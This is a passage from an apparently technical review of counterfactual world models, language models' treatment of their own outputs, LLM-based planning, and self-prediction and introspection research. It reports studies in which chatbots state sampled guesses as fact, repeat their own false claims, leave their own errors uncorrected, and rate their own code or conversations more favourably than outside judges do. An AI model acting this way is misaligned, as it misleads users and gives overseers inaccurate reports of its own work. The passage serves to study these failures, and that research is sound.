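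The benchmark has 186 cases. In each, a model received 1.5 seconds of history and predicted the next second. Its score was 0 if the predicted video resembled the run without the event, 1 if it matched the true counterfactual, and ½ if it was equally similar to both. Vista scored 0.38, and DrivingWorld, which generates video piece by piece the way a language model generates text, scored 0.31. Both models' predictions were therefore closer to the run without the event.

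Zhang and colleagues then supplied the missing evidence without retraining either model. Their method estimates how far away each point in the recorded frames is, builds a coloured three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, and works out how it would look from the car's new position. The world model fills in whatever the recording did not show. To check where the improvement came from, they also tested a simpler version that used a single frame from the right moment, the wrong moment or the wrong drive. The table gives the event score (higher is better) and a measure of visual difference from the true counterfactual (lower is better).

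| Evidence from after the action | Vista: event | Vista: difference | DrivingWorld: event | DrivingWorld: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| One frame, right moment | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| One frame, half a second early | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One frame, similar event in another drive | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Full method | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

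Evidence from another drive scored almost as well on the event as evidence from the correct drive, so the event score mostly measures whether a similar vehicle appears. The visual difference shows that the scene is wrong.

Nearly all the gain in the event score came from moving the recorded pixels into the new view, before the world model filled in the rest. The experiment therefore confirms what information was missing but does not show that either model can infer a hidden state from that information. Neither model had been trained on CARLA's graphics, which may also have lowered their scores.

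The other vehicles in the benchmark follow fixed scripts and never react to the car. Zhang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the horizon is short and human drivers take about a second to respond. Over longer periods, the method would copy behaviour that the new action should have changed. For example, it would predict that a pedestrian keeps walking even if they would have stopped when the car slowed down. Deciding who was liable for a crash would often require predicting such reactions.

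### Why recordings are not enough

Moving pixels works for a red car because the camera eventually films the car. An ocean current or a worn motor may never be visible, so a model has to infer it from its effects. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that recorded transitions alone do not determine how to make this inference.

The proof uses two worlds that produce statistically identical records. In both, a boat sails north or south in weather that nobody recorded, and on either heading it is equally likely to cover any distance between 0 and 1 kilometre. In the first world, the weather affects both headings alike, so a boat that covered 0.9 km going north would also have covered 0.9 km going south. In the second, weather that helps on one heading hinders on the other, so that boat would have covered only 0.1 km going south. Each trip has only one heading, and the distances recorded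 for each heading have the same distribution in both worlds. Nobody could therefore tell the worlds apart from the records, however many trips they covered, even if a coin toss decided every heading.

Choosing actions at random would remove confounding but not this problem. Storing the random numbers does not remove it either, because a generator can fit every record perfectly with either pairing of the random numbers for north and those for south. Reusing the numbers shows what would have happened in the generator's world, which may differ from what would have happened in the real one.

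### Reusing the surprise

The paper adds an assumption about physics: the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, as a boat's engine and a current do. Over a short time their effects then nearly add up, so the disturbance shifts the outcome by about the same amount whichever action the agent takes. If μ(z, a) is the model's average prediction from situation z under action a, and z′ is the outcome that followed action a, the estimate for another action a′ is

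ẑ(a′) = z′ + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

Suppose the model predicts that a boat will end at position 1 on its chosen heading, but the boat ends at 3. The current has pushed it 2 further than average. The model's prediction for another heading is 5, so the estimate of where the boat would have ended on that heading is 5 + 2 = 7. An ordinary world model would still predict 5, because it doesn't take into account where the boat actually ended.

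The rule fails when the disturbance scales the command. If half of all motors deliver 50% of the commanded movement and half deliver 150%, the average prediction equals the command. A boat with a weak motor, commanded to move 2 forwards, moves only 1, a surprise of −1. For a command of 2 backwards, the rule predicts −2 − 1 = −3, but the same boat would have moved −1. A prediction of −2, which ignores the observed outcome, would have been closer.

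In general, the rule's average squared error, relative to that of the best prediction that ignores the outcome, is

ρ = Var(Y(a′) − Y(a)) / Var(Y(a′))

where Y(a) is the outcome under action a and the variance is over disturbances. Reusing the surprise helps when ρ is below 1. It is 0 if the effects add exactly and 4 in the motor example. For smooth, separate forces that noticeably affect the outcome, ρ falls roughly with the square of the duration, so halving a short time step cuts it to about a quarter. But calculating ρ requires outcomes for two actions under the same disturbance, which ordinary recordings lack.

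The experiments applied this rule to JEPAs (joint-embedding predictive architectures), which predict learned features of the next image instead of its pixels. The models were trained only on ordinary transitions. In four simulators, including a robot hand and a ball-in-cup game, the models' predictions explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes without the rule and 86–96% with it. A predictor given the simulator's exact rules and state, but not the disturbance, explained about 50%. Giving the rule an outcome from a different disturbance removed the benefit. Reaching 90–94% for a simulated underwater vehicle took sixteen times as much data.

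These scores come from applying the rule to physical quantities, such as joint angles, that a separate network estimates from the features. Training that network requires labelled frames. Applying the rule directly to the features requires no labels and still gave 73–94% in the four simulators. The rule does not work on raw pixels, because adding and subtracting whole images leaves faint copies of the boat instead of moving it.

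The rule's failures matched the theory. When a fault scaled the robot hand's commands, the rule explained at most 11% of the variance, compared with 41–42% without the fault. The rule also failed to predict the velocity of a block that the robot might touch, even with exact average predictions, because a small change in the command can determine whether contact happens. All these tests were in simulation, with actions drawn at random, so confounding could not bias the average predictions that the rule needs.

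### Whether several imagined futures fit one world

A planner that compares several futures also assumes that they all take place in the same world. Suppose a video model predicts two pushes of a cube. Both videos may look plausible, but the first may require a slippery table and the second a rough one. The planner would then attribute a difference caused by the table to the push.

*OneWorld* (He, Ding and Yang, 2026) measures this inconsistency with a simulator. It generates three futures from one starting scene, finds the physical settings that best reproduce each one separately, and then finds the single setting that best reproduces all three. The *shared-world gap* is how much the average error rises when one setting must fit all three futures. For an ordinary model on the cube task, the error rose from 0.075 to 0.098, a gap of 0.023.

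To reduce the gap, He and colleagues trained a network to classify whether a group of action-and-outcome pairs could come from the same physical world. The training groups came from a simulator that ran different actions under either the same or different hidden physics. They used the network's output to train the video model and to steer generation. On average across tasks with a cube, a rope and poured water, this reduced the gap by 84% and made each predicted future slightly more accurate.

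Giving all three futures the same random noise widened the gap to 0.030 on the cube task. This fits the proof about recorded transitions, because ordinary training doesn't tie a particular random number to a particular friction. A method modelled on *Twin Rollouts* did better, with a gap of 0.016, and OneWorld's gap was smaller still, at 0.004.

A small gap shows that the futures are consistent with each other. They could still all share the wrong friction, though He and colleagues report that the settings recovered from OneWorld's videos stayed close to the simulator's. OneWorld starts from an initial image without an observed outcome, so it makes predictions about interventions consistent but does not answer the investigator's question about a recorded drive.

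### When a planner needs a counterfactual

An agent choosing its next action has not yet seen the outcome, so to get the best result on average, it needs only an accurate prediction for each action. Comparing the actions under the same imagined circumstances can still save computation. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) shows that if two equally variable plans have results with a correlation of 0.9, comparing them this way takes a tenth as many simulated futures for the same precision.

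An agent that must limit how often a change of plan does harm needs to know more than average results. Suppose a robot's current plan succeeds 50% of the time and an alternative succeeds 60%. If the alternative works in every situation where the current plan does, switching never turns a success into a failure. If it fails in most of those situations, switching could do so up to 40% of the time. The average gain is ten percentage points in both cases. Yang and colleagues propose a planner that rejects changes with too high a chance of harm, but they have published only the design of its experiments, and its estimate of harm depends on structural assumptions that ordinary recordings cannot confirm.

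Assigning blame requires a counterfactual too. If a robot drops a cup, its designers may want to know whether another grip would have held it under the same conditions. If so, the choice of grip was at fault; otherwise, the failure was unavoidable. A prediction averaged over all possible cups and surfaces cannot distinguish the two cases.

Counterfactuals can also help an agent learn more from a single episode. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) inferred the hidden circumstances of recorded episodes, then replayed the episodes with different actions. They tested this on a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which the agent sees little of the board at any moment. The rules for moving boxes are simple, but generating realistic boards is hard, so it helps to recover boards from real episodes. If the model could generate situations perfectly, ordinary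 simulation would give the same results on average.

In *Counterfactual World Models*, a planner had to find the command that would have reached a goal under the disturbance that had just occurred. It succeeded in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the exact simulator but not the outcome. Reusing the surprise for later actions helped only when the disturbance persisted. Over three consecutive steps with a lasting fault, it raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. It made little difference when each step brought a new disturbance, and it lowered success by 4 to 15 percentage points when there was no disturbance.

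## Whether a language model separates its own outputs from the world's replies

A robot's world model usually receives actions through a separate input, so motor commands cannot be confused with camera images. A language model has only one input, a sequence of tokens that contains the user's messages, the results of web searches and other tools, and everything the model has written so far. One network assigns probabilities to all of it. According to Dubois, the model stores no separate state of the world and infers the state again from the text at each step. If the model writes something false, its later inferences are based on text that includes the false statement.

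### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a jacket is waterproof, and the chatbot has no information about that jacket. Half of the shop's jackets are waterproof. In the conversations from which the model learned, human clerks looked the product up and gave the right answer 95% of the time. The model has nothing to look up and happens to sample the answer "yes". If it then treats its answer as it would treat a clerk's, the probability that the jacket is waterproof becomes

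(0.95 × ½) / (0.95 × ½ + 0.05 × ½) = 0.95

although the true probability is still one half. When the customer asks what to wear on a rainy hike, the chatbot will confidently recommend the jacket. This is the same self-delusion as in the game with the prize and the frog. The clerks' answers depended on the product, and the model's answer did not.

If the customer had written "this jacket is waterproof", the model should have raised the probability of that claim somewhat, because the customer may have read the label. The correct response to a sentence therefore depends on who wrote it and what they knew.

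A model should still use its own earlier words, since it may have promised a discount or added up a long bill. The total adds no new evidence about the prices, but it saves the model from repeating the calculation. The model should treat its text as a record of what it said and worked out, without counting it as independent evidence that it was right.

### How training marks out the model's turns

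Developers partly restore the action variable when they turn a text predictor into a chat model. They first add *role markers*, special tokens that show where the user's turn, the model's turn or a tool's result begins. These work like action labels on a video, since they indicate which parts of the sequence the agent produced.

Developers then usually train the model only on its own turns. The loss is

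−Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. In the original training on general text, mₜ is 1 everywhere. In chat training it is 1 in the model's turns and 0 elsewhere, so the network still reads the user's messages and the tool results but no longer learns to predict them. It practises choosing actions and stops practising the prediction of what comes back.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the replies that earned a high reward more likely. If the chatbot guesses about the jacket, builds on the guess and gets a low score, it can learn to check first. This resembles retraining a model on its own actions, which in theory removes self-delusion.

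These methods together arguably solve the problem, since the markers identify the model's actions and reinforcement learning teaches it their consequences. A model that can identify its own text and how it was generated can even use ordinary conditioning without drawing false conclusions from that text.

The opposing argument is that a role marker shows whose turn it is, but not what the writer of that turn knew. In supervised chat training, a person or another model wrote the assistant's turns, perhaps with the product page open. The network then learns that statements in those turns are usually true, which misleads it when a statement is its own guess. Reinforcement learning corrects this only where the mistake affects the reward. A grader who scores one reply at a time will not see that a guess causes an error three turns later.

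### Recognising one's own text

G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether chat models respond differently to text they wrote themselves in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They measured the entropy of the model's prediction for each next token, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely. For a chat version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the median was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, the equivalent of about six equally likely tokens.

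Chat replies may simply be easier to predict than web pages, so five chat models also answered the same 20 questions and read one another's answers. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The version of Llama without chat training showed no such difference. The effect was also absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

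OLMo 3's developers published versions of the model from several stages of training, which show when the effect appears. The effect was absent before chat training. Supervised training produced it, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between pairs of answers extended it to the model's text in the user's turn and to text without markers, and reinforcement learning strengthened it in all three settings. Supervised and preference training used text that the model had not generated during that training, so recognition did not require practice on its own outputs.

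Familiarity seems to be part of the mechanism. G. and Lindsey found internal activity that tracks how surprising the last token was. When they artificially raised this activity, the model became less certain about the next token. A model usually predicts its own words well, so its certainty stays high.

These results support the idea that chat training leads a model to distinguish its own text from other people's, but they do not show that the model gives its own guesses less weight. The measure concerns the next word, not the truth of what the model has written, and a chatbot that mistook its own "yes" for evidence would also become more certain after reading it. The experiments also used simple prompts without tools. An agent that searches the web alternates between its own text and long passages by others, and nobody knows how well it recognizes its own text in that setting.

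### The same words under another name

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for errors carried over from earlier assistant turns in real conversations. They had GPT-5.2 write new replies at 729 points in 150 recorded chats, and a second model classified the results. An earlier assistant turn had caused a problem in 14.3% of the replies. Most often the model followed an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. In 30 cases it reused unsuitable code, and in 27 cases, or 3.7% of all replies, it repeated a false claim as fact.

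They then replaced the earlier assistant replies with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in all 96 replies from the three most common categories, so conversation length was not the cause. But the replacement also removed the false facts and the bad code, so this control cannot show that their place in the assistant's turn mattered. GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, though it had written none of it, which suggests that it treated the filler as its own output.

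Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the error and changed the speaker. The same wrong answer or faulty step appeared either at the start of the model's own reply or in the user's message, and the test was whether the model still reached the right final answer. The *blind spot* is

1 − P(correct | error in own turn) / P(correct | error in user's turn)

If a model recovers from 60% of the errors in the user's message but only 21% of those in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5%. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to real mistakes in mathematical solutions.

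The models therefore had the knowledge to correct many errors that they left uncorrected. The likely cause is the training data. A typical example in ordinary chat data sets contains no word such as "wait" or "but" that would signal a correction, so a model learns not to correct the assistant's statements. When Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot on school mathematics fell from 97% to 35%. Adding only the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%.

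Reasoning models, which learn to write out and check their work, had little or no blind spot. One reached the right answer slightly more often when the error was in its own turn (92%) than when it was not (89%).

The size of the blind spot depends on how the experiment is designed. The models had not made the planted errors themselves, and the two conditions differ in more than the speaker, since the model continues a reply in one and starts a new reply in the other. When Tsui showed models mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected, but presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

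Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how a model responds to a true record of its own choice. Google's Gemma 3 picked one of two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then either showed or hid its first answer, and either included supposed advice from another model or did not. Averaged over the kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible.

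The model had chosen its first answer from the question alone, so seeing that answer gave it no new evidence about the city. Some of the difference could be harmless consistency, because an unsure model that samples again will sometimes switch answers for no reason. But seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, as self-delusion predicts. However, the model gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer, compared with advice that agreed, so it was not simply stubborn.

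Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models, including reasoning models, rated the same code as more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a 2026 study of medical conversations, a panel of models ranked its own conversations higher than outside judges ranked the same ones, at every length tested. This is weaker evidence because it compares different judges, whose differing standards could produce the result even if the panel did not recognise its own conversations.

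A practical remedy is to keep less of the model's text. Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, and the new replies were often at least as good as those written with the full history. A summary can still contain the claim about the jacket, so summarizing reduces the problem but doesn't remove its cause.

### Models that act and models that predict

Training a language model to choose its own words could make it worse at predicting text written by others. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The tuned versions were worse at predicting the next token in nine collections of text, including chat data similar to their tuning data. They were still worse after both the original and tuned models had trained further on each collection.

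The tuned models were very good at predicting their own text. They gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 of a tuned model's 100 replies to a prompt. Whole passages recurred in the same order, with more varied text between them.

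They suggest that this is a consequence of acting. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to be able to rely on what it will write later, so it benefits from making itself predictable, but a model of other people's text has to preserve how unpredictable they really are. If so, one network may not be able to do both perfectly, and a system might need a separate world model.

In later work on recognition, G. and Lindsey found that the low uncertainty is concentrated in the assistant's turn and in the model's own text, so chat training does not make a model equally certain about everything it reads. They also found that the outline affects the response before the first word. Asked 50 times to think of a food and discuss it, a chat model chose the same food far more consistently than the original model did. When they forced it to begin with a different food, its uncertainty rose. But they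 measured uncertainty, not accuracy, so their results do not establish how much worse newer models have become at prediction.

### Planning inside a language model

Any such loss matters when an agent uses a language model to simulate the world. Ni, Liu and colleagues tested this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (October 2026) with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets. All the orders take effect together, and a game engine can compute the true result of any set of orders. The models learned from human games in which the players could not negotiate.

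If a is the agent's orders, b the other players' orders, h the history and o the next board, the prediction is

P(o | h, a) = Σ_b P(b | h, a) P(o | h, a, b)

The first factor is a forecast of the other players' orders, and the second is the rules of the game. Ni and colleagues measured how often a model predicted the whole next board correctly when it was given those orders and when it was not.

| Model | Given everyone's orders | Given only the agent's orders |
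|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, prompted | 29.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol, prompted | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 59.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Assuming that every given order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% |

The small models learned the rules fairly well from 20,000 examples and did better than much larger chat models that had no training on the game. Without the other players' orders, every model did badly, and larger models and longer histories helped little. The main difficulty is therefore missing information about the other players, which a separate variable for the agent's own action would not supply.

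The first factor also has a confounding problem. The players write their orders at the same time, so a planner should use P(b | h), in which the agent's orders are not evidence about the others'. In games with private talks, an order to support a neighbour's attack is good evidence that the two players have made a deal. A planner that is only considering the order has no such deal, but a model that conditions on the order will still predict the neighbour's help. The games in this study had no talks, so the error should be small.

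To test actions that nobody had taken, Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders and ran the engine again. In some cases the next board stayed the same. The larger Qwen3 model still predicted a difference in 60% of these cases when it was given only the agent's orders, and in 29% when it was given everyone's. Without the other players' orders, the model has to predict their moves, and it can predict different moves for each of the agent's options and then attribute the difference to the agent. GPT-6 Sol did worse with the extra information, wrongly predicting a difference in 83% of cases, up from 40%.

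These errors carried over into plans. An agent played ten phases of the game inside a model, and the researchers then replayed its orders in the engine against a program that imitates human players. A plan succeeded if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres, the territories that players compete for, as it had at the start. When the fine-tuned models and GPT-6 Sol received only the agent's orders, plans made inside them succeeded more often in the simulation than plans made in the engine did in the engine. The same plans succeeded far less often when replayed in the engine. Even when the models received every player's orders, replayed plans did worse than plans made in the engine.

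As the agent considered more sets of orders per turn, up to ten, the predicted gain of the best set kept rising, but the real gain hardly changed. The highest of ten inaccurate forecasts is often the one that overestimates the gain most. When the model was given everyone's orders, the same procedure helped, and a small model trained on 320,000 examples did nearly as well as the engine.

### Foresight or a reminder

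Some agents use one language model as both planner and simulator. The model proposes several actions, writes down what it expects to observe after each, scores the actions using these predictions, and takes the best. WebDreamer, a web agent of this kind, had a success rate of 37%, compared with 26% for an agent without written predictions. The gain could have come from what the predictions said or just from having more text about each option.

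Chen and Chen (November 2026) used a placebo-style test to separate these explanations in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*. They kept the planner fixed and changed only the notes. They ran the test in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks in which a program can calculate the best action. The table shows how often three models chose that action in 1,590 separate decisions.

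| Note beside each action | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 27B | Gemma, 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true next observation | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| True observations attached to the wrong actions | 56.2% | 74.5% | 74.2% |

True notes helped the models and misplaced ones hurt, so the models were using them. Their own simulations helped no more than the neutral text. In one case, Llama stood at a bin that held the CD it needed. Going to the bin again would have done nothing, but Llama's simulation of that move described arriving there and finding a CD, which raised the move's score above that of picking the CD up.

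Llama described 86% of impossible actions as successful. This may be partly because it conditioned on the action as evidence about the situation. People who write "go to the bin" are usually somewhere else, and people who write "put down the mug" are usually holding one, so an action in recorded text is good evidence that it was possible. That inference fails when a planner is only trying the action out. The two larger models described impossible actions as successful about a quarter of the time, and the impossible actions they did recognise were mostly ones they would have avoided anyway. Simulations written by Qwen raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points because they contained knowledge that Llama lacked.

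Whole games gave a different result. The table shows the share of 134 new games that each model completed.

| Method | Qwen, 27B | Gemma, 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first action that comes to mind | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Score several actions, no notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Notes that recall earlier observations | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Notes with the model's own simulations | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Notes with the true next observation | 88.8% | 77.6% |

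For Qwen, simulation worked as well as seeing the true result, although the objects it imagined finding were there only 32% of the time. Notes that predicted nothing and only repeated what the agent had seen earlier gave two-thirds of the benefit, so the model's text was useful here as a record. A note puts what the planner knows about each place next to the decision, so the planner doesn't have to search the history of a long game for it.

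The evidence from Gemma is weaker. Its simulations improved on scoring without notes, but only brought performance back to about the level of taking the first action it proposed. The study also tests only one-step lookahead in a single game with fixed rules, so it doesn't rule out real foresight elsewhere.

### When a separate simulator helps

A simulator can help an agent more if it has learned something the agent doesn't know. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict the next observation, using expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. The agent decides how many steps to imagine, reads the imagined future and then acts. With a 7-billion-parameter agent that had no training on the tasks, this method completed 36% of ALFWorld games, compared with 17% for ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning and action.

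With training, the agent completed 85% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 68% for an agent that only imitated experts. It also did better on unfamiliar science tasks (59% against 49%) and online shopping (60% against 52%). But an agent that learned to predict consequences during its own training completed 83% of the ALFWorld games. Most of the benefit in ALFWorld may come from learning what actions do, as it did for the robot model OneWM, and less from simulating them before each decision. The comparison did not include placebo notes.

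*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Env, a system in which a separate model with a stored state simulates the environment. The system extracts rules and examples from old interaction logs. When an agent deletes a file, the simulator proposes both a reply and a change to the state, and a program checks the change before saving it. If the agent later tries to read the file, the simulator can return an error even though the deletion produced no visible output. Actions that agents chose inside this simulator remained valid in the real environment more often than actions chosen inside an ordinary prompted model.

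A simulator should also stay consistent with what it has invented. If it makes up a file called "budget", that file has to be there on the next turn, because the simulator's text determines what exists in the imagined world. A chatbot that treats its guess about a jacket the same way is making a mistake, because the jacket exists outside the conversation. The same network may have to treat its outputs as facts in one case and as guesses in the other, and only the context indicates which is appropriate.

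Even an imperfect simulator can provide useful practice. Ni and colleagues trained small models to play Diplomacy by imitating successful games. Models trained on 1,000 real games succeeded 47.5% of the time. Adding 1,000 games imagined by a language model raised this to 53.5%, nearly as much as adding 1,000 real ones (54.0%). The best result, 59.5%, came from training on the original 1,000 real games but starting with a network that had already learned to predict the game from 320,000 examples. Learning to predict first therefore improved acting, even though learning to act had made models worse at prediction in the earlier comparison.

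## Whether models can predict their own behaviour

An agent choosing its next action often has to estimate what it will do afterwards. Suppose a coding agent can either patch a faulty program, which is worth 3, or rewrite it. The rewrite is worth 10 if the agent finishes it and −4 if the agent gives up halfway. If q is the probability that it will finish, rewriting is worth

10q − 4(1 − q) = 14q − 4

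which is more than 3 only when q is above ½. A world model may predict correctly what every edit would do to the program, but q depends on the agent.

A planner that sets all of its later actions in advance doesn't need q, because it can evaluate a complete sequence and then carry it out. This works for a few movements of a robot arm. In a long task, there are too many sequences to compare, and the right later actions depend on observations the agent has not made yet. The agent then needs to forecast its own choices. In the theory of agents that predict themselves, the self-model provides this forecast. An inexact forecast can be good enough. An agent that believes q is 0.9 when it is actually 0.6 will still choose correctly, but one that believes q is 0.6 when it is actually 0.4 will start a rewrite it should have avoided.

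### Accuracy and privileged access

A model can predict itself accurately without any special knowledge of itself. For example, most models could predict that they, or each other, would answer "36" to 9 × 4. *Privileged access* means an advantage in predicting or reporting on oneself that an equally informed outsider lacks. In the standard test, two models learn from the same examples of the first model's behaviour, then predict what the first model will do in new cases. If the first model predicts better, it probably used something other than the examples.

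A planner benefits from an accurate forecast whatever its source. Privileged access matters when designers choose which model should make the forecast. If the agent has no privileged access to its own behaviour, a separate model trained on the agent's past behaviour could predict its actions as well as the agent could.

In 2024, Laine and colleagues asked language models to predict their own output in Predict Tokens, a task in their Situational Awareness Dataset. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with a second model. In a typical question, the model had to predict the second letter of the word it would write if it were continuing a list of animals. In others, it had to predict whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brought more wealth. The model had to reply without written reasoning, so it could not write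 out the answer and then inspect it.

Models that had not been trained to predict their own behaviour did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama with only 31.8% accuracy. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

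Binder and colleagues then changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%. A stored record of its earlier answers could not explain this. The likely mechanism is *self-simulation*, in which the network internally works out its answer and then the property the question asks about, such as the answer's second letter.

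Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. A network cannot write a whole story internally before producing its first word. In another test, the models predicted whether they would abandon an answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. The training also did not clearly improve a model's ability to coordinate with a copy of itself, which the twins in the prisoner's dilemma would need.

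### A similar model as the outsider

GPT-4o may predict Llama badly only because the two models differ in training data and design. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by comparing 21 open models, some of which were nearly identical. A few differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

They measured each model's preference between two words in two ways. The direct measure is

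Δ = log P(w₁ | c) − log P(w₂ | c)

where c is the preceding text and P is the probability the model gives to each word. For the other measure, they asked the model which word was the better continuation and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies. If models had privileged access, a model's replies would match its own direct preferences better than those of a near-copy.

They found no such advantage, either for word prediction or for judgements about grammar. One model's replies matched another's direct preferences more closely when the two models were more alike, and a model's replies matched its own preferences no better than this similarity would predict. The models usually picked the grammatical sentence, so they had understood the questions. But they had not been trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't show that the trained models in *Looking Inward* lacked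 privileged access.

If a model predicts itself by self-simulation, a near-copy can run almost the same simulation and get almost the same answer. The model's lack of advantage over its near-copy is therefore less informative than the weak match between its replies and its own direct preferences. For grammar, the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.25, so the models were not answering the question by using the probabilities that govern their writing.

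Self-reports can also be correct because the model has read its own text. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same sentences, and both did about as well as guessing.

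Based on this evidence, the paper proposes a stricter definition of introspection, under which the model must learn about its internal state by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is relevant to planning because anyone with a copy of an agent can find out what it would do by running it, so a self-forecast is useful mainly when it takes less computation than a run.

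### Forecasts without written reasoning

The tests in Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, come closer to what a planner needs. In one, a model reads an ethical dilemma with two options and predicts which it would choose after reasoning at length, but has to answer at once. The researchers compare three sets of probabilities:

- p, how often the model chooses each option when it does reason at length
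- p′, its immediate forecast of that choice
- p*, its immediate answer to the dilemma itself

For GPT-5.2, p′ was much closer to p than p* was. The model could therefore partly predict how reasoning would change its answer, which is what the coding agent has to do when it estimates q.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because closeness is measured by the divergence D_KL(p ‖ p′), which penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose the model ends up choosing the first option 70% of the time, but its immediate answers favour that option 99% of the time. The divergence is about 1.1 bits. A forecast of 50% for each option has a divergence of only about 0.1 bits, even though it contains no information about the choice. Asking a model to predict itself may simply make it less certain, so a better control would be an immediate answer with its confidence reduced by a fixed amount.

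The benchmark also asked models to predict a particular word of their next reply, identify which of several similar questions had produced a reply, and write clues that would let a fresh copy guess a secret word. Without any special training, models were on average better at these tasks when the target was their own behaviour rather than another model's (p = 0.02). Naphade and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, but they did not compare each model with a near-copy, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

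### Self-modelling and introspection

A model can describe itself correctly without introspecting. For example, it may say that it is a transformer because it learned this sentence in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a description introspective. The description must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. That influence must be internal and not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, not just put the state into words. Lindsey had only indirect evidence for the last condition.

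Lindsey inserted a pattern of activity that represented a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model's network and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was inserted at a suitable strength and place. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable.

In another of these experiments, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the network's activity before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its judgement therefore depended partly on a trace of what it had been about to say. An agent with a reliable trace of this kind could tell its own actions from text that somebody else had placed in its turn, which it could not do from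 role markers alone.

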